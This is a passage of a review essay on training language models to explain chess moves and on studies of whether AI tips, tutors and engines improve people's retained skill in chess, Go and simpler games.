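That first round used about 8,600 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time. Bhaskar and colleagues then improved the system over seven further rounds, using a loop that resembles AlphaZero's training but works on text:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It separately explains the position after each of those moves.
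3. If one of these later explanations recommends a serious mistake, the program starts again from that later position, because the model isn't yet reliable there.
4. Otherwise, a second language model merges the three later explanations into one for the original position. Its instructions forbid it to add anything of its own.
5. The program compares the main line of the merged explanation with the model's original line at the first move where they differ. It discards the merged version if that move is worse, and trains the model on the rest.

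Suppose the model rates a rook move highly, but its explanation of the resulting position shows that the opponent can fork the rook and king. The merged explanation will then be that the rook move is bad because it allows the fork. After training on many such texts, the model should detect similar forks without first writing an explanation of the resulting position.

The system's rating rose from 1782 before the loop to 2697 after it. On the same scale, the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730. Each model played only 32 games, so the ratings could easily be off by 100 points. In the table, a mistake is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The last three columns are scores out of 5.

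| Model | Elo | Puzzles, first move sound | Puzzles, whole line sound | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| C1 | Lost every game | 43.2% | – | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN's lead on first moves is large. Its two-point lead over Gemini on whole lines could be chance, even with 1,000 puzzles.

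### Better moves with worse reasons

An explanation has structural coherence if its moves are legal and sound, and conceptual coherence if the ideas in it, such as forks and weak squares, are present in the position. On the scale Bhaskar and colleagues used, a 3 for conceptual coherence meant a generally correct analysis with serious invented ideas, and a 2 meant most of the ideas were invented. QUEEN averaged 2.76, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.61.

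GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it may have rated its own writing too highly. But it also rated Gemini's concepts well above QUEEN's, so that bias can't be the whole explanation. QUEEN played far better than the model whose explanations it first learned from, but described the ideas behind its moves less accurately.

This is unsurprising because the training loop compares moves with Stockfish's evaluations at several points but never checks whether what an explanation calls a fork is actually one. If an explanation of a later position contains an invented idea, the merged explanation can include it, and the model then trains on it. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

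In one sample explanation, QUEEN sensibly recommends a queen move to c2 but writes that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with the bishop pair without mentioning that White has both bishops too. Neither error affects the choice of move, so the loop creates no pressure to remove them, but a beginner might be misled by both.

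It is also unclear how faithful QUEEN's explanations are. On 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the Leela network 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't simply copy the network's move and then make up a reason for it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the reasons QUEEN writes determined its move. The researchers tested QUEEN against engines, on puzzles and with the language-model judge, but did not measure how people played after reading its explanations.

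*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether access to a network's activity improves explanations. The paper's model, LLAMIA, can query a Leela network about any position. Each query returns the best moves with their probabilities and values as text, along with 32 vectors computed from the network's activity, which LLAMIA reads like extra words. An otherwise identical version gets only the text.

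LLAMIA earned higher rewards in training than the text-only version on all six of Harini and colleagues' chess tasks, which included commentary, rating the difficulty of puzzles and predicting human moves. In their study with people, participants also preferred LLAMIA's commentary for its strategic insight and depth. The study tested whether LLAMIA's play could pass as human, but not whether people played better after reading its commentary.

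### Ideas that apply to other boards

A true explanation may teach little if its idea applies to only one position. Press and Golubev therefore score the ideas in an explanation by how well they carry over to new positions. They call each idea a motif and write it as a short program that returns yes or no for any position.

They took 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it. For each position, they used Stockfish to produce three groups of boards:

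- Positives, which follow the good move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives, which follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives, which follow the good move until a later error loses the advantage.

A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs that hold for the first group and not for the second. Press and Golubev then test each motif on eight new boards from each group. Its generalisation score is

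$$G = \min(a_{\text{pos}},\, a_{\text{neg}},\, a_{\text{near}})$$

where each $a$ is the share of correct answers in one group.

In one position, the good move was a pawn capture on d4 and the weaker one a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" was true of the positives and false of the negatives, so it seemed to explain the difference. But the pawn was still on d6 in a nearby negative, where the advantage had gone. A motif that was right on all the positives and negatives but wrong on all the nearby negatives would have an average accuracy of 67% but a generalisation score of min(1, 1, 0) = 0. The pawn only indicates which move someone played earlier, so learning to value it would teach a student nothing useful.

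Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, searches for motifs before it is given a position to explain. A language model proposes one motif at a time for 100 rounds. A program tests each one on 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where they are clearly worse. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the first set and 5.5% of the second, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The language model then gets a list of which proposals failed and why, and tries again.

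To explain a particular move, BinProp multiplies each motif's gap by how well it fits the example boards, and picks the motifs with the highest results. This is the average generalisation score for each model, with and without the method:

| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
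| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Every model improved, though DeepSeek's gain could be due to chance. When asked directly, even Fable 5 and Opus 5 tended to state where particular pieces stood. Kim's concept-guided commentary scored 5.1% when Press and Golubev ran it with Fable 5.

On this measure, a program that answered yes or no at random for every board would average about 35%, because the score is the worst result among three groups of eight boards, which would be about 2.8 correct answers. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to stay true or false throughout a line of play, so when a motif fails, it often fails on a whole group. The score is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much chess an explanation contains.

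The generalisation score does seem to reflect something about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and checked how often the evaluators agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluators built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

A motif that generalises may still be hard for a person to use. A coach could teach one of Opus 5's motifs, which applies when the opponent has a bad minor piece, meaning a knight with few safe squares or a bishop trapped behind its own pawns. But 19 of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, often with extra conditions about material and king safety. The experiments with the Island Game suggest that people can absorb only a few conditions at once. If so, the highest-scoring motifs may not be the best ones to teach.

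Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those that the same models wrote when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, but the 95% confidence interval (48.5% to 70.9%) includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same question made the same choice only 63% of the time. Press and Golubev didn't ask the players to play any positions afterwards.

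One advantage of BinProp over freely written explanations is that a program first fills in a sentence template with the facts that made the motif true, such as which squares a bishop attacks. A language model then rewrites the text for readability, and the program checks the facts it can verify, including piece locations and material. This should catch claims that put a piece on the wrong square, though not every mistaken judgement.

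### Rules that players could follow

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues consider a learned strategy successful if a person can understand it and it measurably improves their play. They find it unclear how to test whether a strategy fits a player's way of thinking, so they propose measures of interpretability as a substitute, including the size of a rule and the number of separate chunks of information in it.

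Their rules recommend moving a piece from one square to another if certain conditions hold. They illustrate the format with the fork, a tactic players already know:

1. Moving the piece produces a new position.
2. In that position, the piece attacks an opposing piece on one square.
3. It also attacks an opposing piece on another square.
4. The two squares are different.

A knight that moves from d5 to e7 and attacks a king on g8 and a queen on c8 meets all four conditions. The same move also meets them when a black bishop on f8 can take the knight, as does a move that attacks two well-protected pawns. The rule is short and easy to read, but a student who followed it literally would often lose the knight.

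A program learns rules automatically by searching for conditions that fit moves beginners played and exclude moves they didn't. Krishnan and colleagues trained it on 1,297 moves and tested it on 100 others. Judged by Stockfish's evaluations, the learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. Random play is a weak baseline, and a rule that imitates beginners isn't obviously worth teaching to them. For the chess experiment, Krishnan and colleagues don't report the interpretability measures or any change in people's play, and they leave both to future work.

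### Students solving puzzles with a description

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), a group in Singapore, measured people's play. They start with the engine's best move in a puzzle, add up to three strong replies by the opponent, and find the engine's answer to each. A language model then turns this small tree of moves into a short description.

Thirty university students each attempted 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, ten without help, ten with the book's solution on screen and ten with a description by OpenAI's o3. The groups of puzzles rotated among the students so that no kind of help always came with the easiest ones. The score is Stockfish's estimate of the student's winning probability at the end of the puzzle. A stricter version of the score checks the student's answers to the opponent's three best replies and follows the reply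 the student handled worst.

| Help on screen | Opponent's best reply only | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Book's solution | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| o3's description | 60.4% | 51.3% |
| Perfect play | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Both kinds of description helped, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. The students had the text in front of them for every move, so the results show assisted performance. The descriptions also indicate what to play, much like an arrow on the board. More surprisingly, the students still fell well short of perfect play.

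Cui and colleagues also had language models solve puzzles with different kinds of help. Naming the relevant themes, such as "fork", didn't help o3, which scored 61.1% with them and 62.2% without. A description of the engine's moves raised its score to 81.3%, but this kind of help may be the least useful for the next puzzle. Press and Golubev tested a version of this method for motifs that carry over to new boards, and it scored only 2.4%. That isn't a fair test of its value as a puzzle hint, but it is a reason to doubt that any improvement from seeing the description would last once it was removed.

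The descriptions also contained invented claims. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen for a knight on d5, then wins Black's queen with a knight fork and comes out a piece ahead. o3 recommended the same capture and fork but called the knight on d5 a pawn. A student could solve the puzzle by following this advice and still misunderstand what White had won.

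## Advice chosen for its effect on people in other games

Nobody seems to have trained a chess explainer on how well people play after reading its explanations. Researchers have come closer in simpler games, where a program can compute the best play and a newcomer can improve within an hour. Some chose advice for its predicted effect on people's results, and a few also tested what people had learned once the advice was removed.

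### The most useful tip

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, had a program look for the one short tip that would help people most. In their game, the player runs a kitchen and must serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Someone has to chop, cook and plate each burger, in that order. The chef chops and cooks quickly but plates slowly, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. The player often has to decide whether to give an idle worker a job they do slowly or have them wait for a better one.

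In its basic form, a tip says to take action $a$ whenever the situation meets a condition $\psi$. The program scores each candidate on games by earlier players who had no tip. Slightly rearranged, the score is

$$G(\psi,a)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{t:\,\psi(s_{i,t})}\bigl[Q^{*}(s_{i,t},a)-Q^{*}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the number of recorded games, $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at step $t$ of game $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is what the player did there. $Q^{*}$ is the best result still possible after an action. A chess version would replace a player's moves with the ones the tip recommends and add up the changes in the engine's evaluation.

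The score gives more weight to severe mistakes than to common ones. Suppose that in 100 games, players make one mistake 80 times, losing 0.1 steps each time, and another 20 times, losing 3 steps each time. Correcting the first would save 8 steps in total, and correcting the second would save 60.

The calculation assumes that people reach much the same situations with the tip as without it. This was roughly true in the kitchen, but in chess a tip might lead to positions the player handles badly, such as those after a sound sacrifice they can't follow up. The published version, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), acknowledges that following a good tip can hurt someone who doesn't adjust their later decisions.

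After collecting games from 355 people, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 2,328 new players to four groups. One group got no tip and another got the program's tip. A third got the tip that earlier players most often recommended, and a fourth got one based on how players' choices most frequently differed from best play. The harder version of the game began with two rounds with a full staff, followed by four without the chef. These are the results for its last round:

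| Source of the tip | Tip | Players who matched the best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Under 1% |
| Earlier players | Server should cook once | Under 1% |
| Most frequent difference | Sous-chef should plate twice | Under 1% |
| Program's score | Server should cook twice | 19% |

Players given the program's tip averaged 37.1 steps, and the best possible was 34. They did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no tip did in their fourth. In an easier version with a full staff throughout, 35% of players given the tip matched the best result, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

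The tip about the sous-chef was also correct, but people did worse with it than with no tip. It concerns the end of the game, when little time can be saved, and may have distracted them from the cooking. The server cooks slowly, and people had just learned not to let the server cook, so they liked the best tip less than the one from earlier players. Fewer people followed the best tip, although the share who did more than doubled over the four rounds.

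Players who saw the program's tip also adopted parts of the best strategy that it didn't mention, such as having the server chop once. Bastani and colleagues conclude that people combined the tip with their own experience. This is plausible, but some of these changes may have followed automatically from the tip. With only two workers left, a server who is busy cooking can't plate, so more of the plating falls to the sous-chef. The tip also stayed on screen in every scored round, so the experiment measured how well people played with its help.

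### Feedback on how people plan

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, taught people a way of planning and then tested them without help. In their game, a spider walks three steps from the centre of a web to its edge, gaining or losing $2 or $4 on the first step, $4 or $8 on the second, and $24 or $48 on the third. The amounts are hidden, but the player can pay $1 to reveal one by clicking on its location. The clicks let a program track how people plan.

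The researchers treated planning as a game to find the best way to plan. A position in this game is what the player knows so far, and a move is either another click or the decision to stop. The program works backwards from the end, much as programmers build a tablebase, to compute the value $Q(b,c)$ of making click $c$ with knowledge $b$.

Suppose the player could click only once, at a cost of $1. An unseen path is worth $0 on average. A click on a final location reveals a gain half the time, and that gain averages $36. Otherwise, the player takes another path. The click is therefore worth $18 − $1 = $17, while a click on a first step is worth only $1.50 − $1 = $0.50. In the full game, the best strategy is also to look at the final locations first and to stop as soon as one shows +$48.

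After each click, the tutor computes how much worse it was than the best option:

$$\text{loss}(b,c)=\max_{c'}Q(b,c')-Q(b,c)$$

In the one-click example, looking at a first step instead of a final location loses $16.50. After a mistake, the game froze for two seconds plus a time proportional to the loss, while the tutor highlighted the better clicks. Players who moved without looking at anything waited 42 seconds.

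Other groups practised without feedback or with feedback only on the spider's first move. After ten practice rounds, everyone took a test without feedback. A score of 0 corresponds to choosing paths at random, and 100 to the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Larger game with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
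| Larger game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Practice and test with equal ranges at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

This is good evidence of retained skill, because a day later people solved harder problems without help and did better than two comparison groups. In the first test, the whole advantage seems to have come from the habit of starting with a final location, which people who had feedback on their planning did in 97.7% of rounds, compared with about 65% in the other groups.

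The feedback on moves was a weak comparison, though, because it judged each move against the best path for someone who knew all the hidden amounts. A person who had planned well could still get a penalty for bad luck. Chess has no hidden information, so feedback on moves should be more informative there.

The road trip tested whether the habit carried over to a different kind of task. Players looked up hotel prices on the way to a city with an airport, and prices varied most in the airport cities, so it again helped to check those cities first. The tutor's group did better than the group that had only practised, but not significantly better than the group that got feedback on its moves. The tutor's group started with an airport city in only 46% of rounds, compared with 39% for both other groups. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer to real life, because people could guess that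 two tasks in one experiment were related. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a game where it had no particular advantage, so they had learned the habit but not when to use it.

A further experiment tested the delays and the information about better clicks separately. Together, they raised the average test score from 75.8 without feedback to 87.5. Scores with only the delays (77.7) or only the information (71.8) did not differ significantly from scores without feedback, so telling people what they should have done was not enough, at least in this game.

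### Planning strategies as readable rules

The tutor never states its strategy. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, developed a method that turns strategies of this kind into flowcharts:

1. A program records the best strategy's decisions in 64 rounds.
2. It groups similar decisions together.
3. It searches for a short logical rule that fits them, using a vocabulary of 14,206 possible conditions.
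4. If no rule scores well enough in the game, it drops the group that is hardest to describe and tries again.
5. The researchers translate the finished rule into questions such as "Is it on the highest level?"

The fourth step loses some fidelity, since the rule may ignore decisions that the original strategy makes, but it gives people a rule short enough to use. The researchers tested flowcharts for three versions of a similar game, in which a monkey climbs a tree. The last two columns show the median player's score per round.

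| Where amounts vary most | Best strategy | Flowchart followed exactly | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Equal at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 4.00 | 6.20 |

The improvement in the second version was not statistically significant, probably because most people look at the first step anyway. The third version needs a more complicated strategy, and simplifying it lowered the possible score by about a quarter, but the flowchart still helped people considerably.

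All of these players could consult the flowchart during the test, and the researchers paid them for following it but paid the others for their scores. In a fourth experiment, people with a flowchart outscored people who got feedback on their first moves, with median scores of 20.1 and 14.3. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that flowcharts can improve decisions more than conventional training. But the experiment compared people who could read the strategy with people who had to work it out. Testing whether people had learned the strategy would require removing both the flowchart and the feedback.

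### Displays trained on people's decisions

All the systems so far rely on a calculation of what should help. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, instead used people's actual decisions to train a program that chooses how to display information. Training repeats three steps:

1. People make decisions using the current displays.
2. A small network learns to predict their decisions from what they saw.
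3. The program adjusts the displays so that this stand-in for a person decides more accurately.

The stand-in only needs to be accurate for displays similar to the current ones, because the researchers keep updating it with new human decisions. These updates also limit the problem of private codes, since a display that only the network could read would fail with the next group of people.

In one experiment, 12 students had to say whether a cloud of points in three dimensions formed an X or an O. The program could change only the viewing angle. Accuracy rose from 68% in the first test round to 91% in the fifth. Most of the improvement probably came from better angles, though the study had no control group to rule out practice. The best angle could depend on the person. For example, a student who associated straight lines with an X might train the program to show any view with many points in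 a line.

In another experiment, online workers decided whether to approve loans, and the program advised them by changing the expression on a realistic face. At first the expressions were arbitrary, and people did worse with the face than without it. After six rounds of training they were right 69% of the time, compared with 57.5% for people who saw only the loan data. A plain numerical prediction helped about as much, but people who saw the face were more likely to report relying on the data at least as much as on the advice (83% compared with 47%).

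The advice here is meant to improve how people perform while they are receiving it. A person who can recognise an X from a helpful angle may be no better at finding that angle on their own. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) has a similar aim in a game about containing wildfires, where an AI limits the actions a player can choose from.

### Coaches that step back

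AI help can improve people's performance without improving the skill they retain. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Their results improved at first, but once they lost access they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, suggests looking at whether people keep solving problems themselves while help is available.

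Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built this concern into the objective. Their coach teaches people to race a simulated drone by mixing an expert program's commands with the learner's:

$$a=\lambda\,a_{\text{expert}}+(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

The coach keeps adjusting $\lambda$, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). Its goal is the "Value of Independence", or how well the learner would do from then on if the coach stopped helping. Calculating this value takes a lot of computation, so in training the researchers instead rewarded the coach for increases in a simulated learner's skill. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a coach that makes such increases more likely does at least as well on the original goal.

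After 40 minutes of training, people's drone-racing lap times fell by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. This is impressive, although 33 people is a small sample for comparing three methods. The simulated learners follow rules the researchers chose, such as that beginners gain most from small successes while skilled learners gain more from mistakes. The results suggest these rules were realistic enough for drone racing, but the rules may not suit chess.

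*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) steers people towards the situations where they have most to learn. A student driver who corners well on the ideal line but can't recover after drifting wide should sometimes practise away from that line. The chess equivalent would be to let a student reach a slightly worse position that they need to learn to defend.

### Different objectives

These systems differ in what they try to improve and in whether anyone tested people without help.

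| System | Form of help | What it tries to improve | Test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | One tip | Predicted results of people who follow it | No |
| Callaway and colleagues | Delays and highlighted clicks | Speed of learning, according to a theory of how people learn | Yes, up to a day later |
| Skirzyński and colleagues | Flowchart | Score of a short rule | No |
| Hilgard and colleagues | Display | People's accuracy while they see it | No |
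| Wang and colleagues | Shared control | Skill of a simulated learner | Yes, after 40 minutes |

Only Hilgard and colleagues used real people's responses in the training loop, and they trained their system to improve how people perform while it is helping them. The two groups that tested whether people retained the skill designed their coaching using a theory or a simulation. So none of the groups directly optimised a system for what real people can do after the help ends.

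*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a program that repeatedly chooses which information a person should consider. Information the person already understands limits mistakes while they learn, whereas more informative facts may improve their decisions only later. The program favours the more informative facts more strongly when it gives more weight to future decisions or when the person learns better. A chess adviser built to win the current game would therefore choose different advice from one built to improve the player's later games.

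### What makes chess harder

Tip selection would be the easiest of these methods to try in chess, because an engine can estimate $Q^{*}$ and Lichess has millions of recorded games by players of every rating. But a single tip covers a large part of the kitchen game, whereas one program for checking chess positions uses 172 concepts. A chess player also has to recognise which concept matters in a given position, a skill the spider game's tutor failed to teach.

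Computing the best way to think would be much harder in chess. The monkey's tree has only 12 locations, but what a player knows about it can take over 16 million possible states. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2022) extends the approach to larger problems by breaking them into parts, but chess is far larger than those. A chess tutor also can't see which lines a player considers unless the player reports them or the tutor tracks the player's eyes.

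Human feedback is expensive even for simple tasks. Hilgard and colleagues collected about 6,000 approve-or-reject decisions for the loan experiment. They recruited new people for every round so that earlier practice wouldn't affect the answers. They found that bonuses made little difference to performance, and they cite research suggesting that about a quarter of such workers multitask or take breaks. If workers differ between rounds, the program may also settle on a display that doesn't suit later users.

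Testing chess lessons on students would take a lot of time. As a rough estimate, suppose one lesson raises students' success on new positions from 40% to 55%, and another does nothing. Telling them apart takes about 170 answers per lesson by the usual statistical standards. If each student answers ten questions in a 20-minute session, one lesson takes 17 students and almost six hours in total, and a thousand lessons take more than 5,600 hours. Training could use less precise scores, but it would then need more lessons. A student who has learned a concept also can't test the next explanation of it as a beginner.

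## What players have learned from engines in practice

Chess players have trained with computers since the late 1970s, and professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs since 2017. Developers built most of these programs to play or analyse, not to teach, but people may have learned from them anyway. It is hard to tell how much, because the keenest players tend to use engines most and might have improved without them. The best solution is to randomly assign players to different kinds of help.

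### Alerts and revealed moves

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied 216 chess club players. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants had at least a year of training and about half were 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, the players practised on a custom app alongside their usual lessons with a coach.

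The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes how the app worked. Students played against an engine set to their own level. At critical moments, they received an alert that the position contained an optimal move, but weren't shown the move. Once they had moved, the app either confirmed their choice or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. All students got these alerts, and one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a likely continuation. In a position where a knight on d5 can fork a king and queen by moving to e7, the alert would reveal only that a strong move exists, while the button would show the move itself.

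The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, which makes the groups similar on average in talent, age, enthusiasm and traits that nobody measured. If one group later plays better by more than chance would explain, the button is the likely cause. The researchers tested the students without AI assistance, so the results measure retained skill. Poulidis summarises the results in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge).

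| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance after 12 weeks | 64% | 30% |
| Requests per game, first week | – | About 5 |
| Requests per game, last week | – | 11 |
| Training games played | – | 24% fewer than the other group |

The improvements are percentages of a performance score, so they don't convert into Elo points. But the difference is large, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that it persisted when the researchers retested the students weeks later. Early in training, the students with the button played better than the others, who eventually caught up despite having less help.

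Part of the difference is probably that students with the button practiced less. They played 24% fewer games, and many said that pressing the button made them feel they had accomplished less. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a gain of 64% to about 49%. That would account for 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, so the students with the button probably also learned less from each game.

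Poulidis attributes this to requests in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests in trivial or far too difficult positions made little difference. This makes sense, since a student loses little by skipping a problem they could already solve or had no chance of solving. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result because the students chose when to press the button.

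The experiment also doesn't show whether the button did harm because students could see the solution before trying to find it or because they could decide when to see it. A third group, for whom the app chose when to reveal moves, would separate the two effects. The paper's title attributes the harm to self-regulation, but revealing moves might do as much harm when the app chooses the timing.

The students knew that the button was hurting their learning. One told the researchers that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". Asked what training they would prefer in future, 40% of the group with the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer. The button did less harm to the learning of students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar students without it. The harm was no smaller for stronger players than for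 beginners.

Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who didn't use the app. But players weren't randomly assigned to use the app, and people who sign up for 12 weeks of extra training may be keener than their clubmates. The experiment shows that the button reduced learning, but it is much weaker evidence that the app as a whole was better than ordinary practice.

### Reviewing wins and losses

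Outside an experiment, players decide for themselves when to consult an engine. On Lichess, anyone can have Stockfish review a finished game for free. The review shows how much each move gained or lost and what the best move would have been. Riedl and Bogert (*Who Benefits from AI?*, 2024) studied how 52,251 people used these reviews over more than five years. Lichess shows whether someone requested a review but not who, so the researchers analyzed only games against bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request. They included up to 50 of these games per person, about 403,000 in total.

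Players requested reviews of 15% of the games, and 71% of players never requested any. They requested reviews after 21% of wins and 11% of losses. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to look at their losses.

The earlier version of the study, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, concluded that reviewing losses improves later play and that reviewing wins makes it worse. In the current version's simple comparison, each reviewed loss is associated with a 0.05-point rise in later accuracy, and each reviewed win with an equal fall. Even 20 reviewed losses would correspond to a rise of only about one point, on a 100-point scale where the average accuracy is 88 and the standard deviation is 6.5.

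Both effects fall to zero when Riedl and Bogert correct for who chooses to use reviews. A player who studies their losses probably also solves puzzles and thinks harder during games, so the gain may not come from Stockfish at all. To isolate the effect of reviews, the researchers needed factors that change how much people use them without otherwise affecting their play. They used whether a player had ever requested a review, since players who hadn't may not know about the feature, and how many reviews other people requested on the same day, which depends partly on whether the servers are working.

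This correction may not be good enough. A player's first review may mean that they have started taking chess more seriously, which would also affect how they play. The same method changed the estimate of players' reluctance to review losses into a slight preference for reviewing them, but the standard error was nine times as large as the new estimate. The study is convincing evidence that a simple comparison exaggerates the effect of reviews, but less convincing evidence that reviews have no effect, especially since it counts a player who glanced at a review the same as one who spent an hour on it.

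Riedl and Bogert also conclude that reviews widen the gap between strong and weak players. Among the stronger half of players, each review was associated with an improvement of 0.037 points, compared with 0.021 among the weaker half. After 50 reviews, the difference would be 0.8 points. These figures are not adjusted for motivation. Riedl and Bogert argue that the observed pattern matters for the skill gap whether or not reviews cause it. But if strong players would have improved just as much by other means, the gap would have widened without the reviews too.

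### The arrival of chess computers

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until about 1989 because of a Western embargo on electronics. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay as a natural experiment to estimate how the computers affected people's play. Their data covered about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

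A comparison of Western players before and after 1977 would not be enough, because books and coaching also improved. Elo ratings are also relative, so they would barely change if everyone improved equally. The researchers therefore used a difference in differences:

$$\text{effect} = (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}})$$

where $W$ is the average rating of Western players and $S$ that of Soviet players. With invented numbers, if Western players rose from 2200 to 2220 while Soviet players rose from 2250 to 2259, the effect would be 20 − 9 = 11 points. The actual calculation compares each player with their own earlier ratings and allows for age.

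The actual estimate was also about 11 points. By the Elo formula, this raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The estimate covers everyone in the region, including people who never used a chess computer, so those who trained with one probably gained more. If a quarter of Western players had trained with one, the average gain among them would have been about 44 points.

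This design can show cause and effect if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel. Gaessler and Piezunka found no systematic difference between them before 1977, a Western lead while only the West had chess computers, and convergence after 1989. Another cause could have produced the same pattern only if it had also reached the West first. The end of the Cold War might explain the convergence, since it also gave Soviet players easier access to foreign books and tournaments.

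But the gains were concentrated among players weaker than the best machine on sale that year, which a general opening of borders wouldn't explain. The pattern weakened when the researchers assumed the machines had been 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. Early chess computers always played the same opening when they had White, so people usually took White when they practised. Western players' moves improved more with White than with Black, though this difference could be due to chance.

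Chess computers seem to have replaced human opponents. Players gained less from them in countries that had more chess events per player, and those with access to the computers entered fewer tournaments. They were also worse at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because a computer rarely blunders, so its users get little practice at punishing mistakes. Another possibility is that players who already win more often have less to gain from a blunder.

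Many of these early computers did little more than play chess, so their users had to work out for themselves why they had lost. The students with the button could avoid this kind of effort.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The best evidence on what the strongest players have learned from engines comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs that anyone could download followed in 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 by comparing each with the choice of KataGo, a superhuman program. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

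Scores were fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply. After 2016, players also tended to make the novel move earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues define this as the first move that makes the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in their data. The table shows average scores relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo, adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game.

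| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

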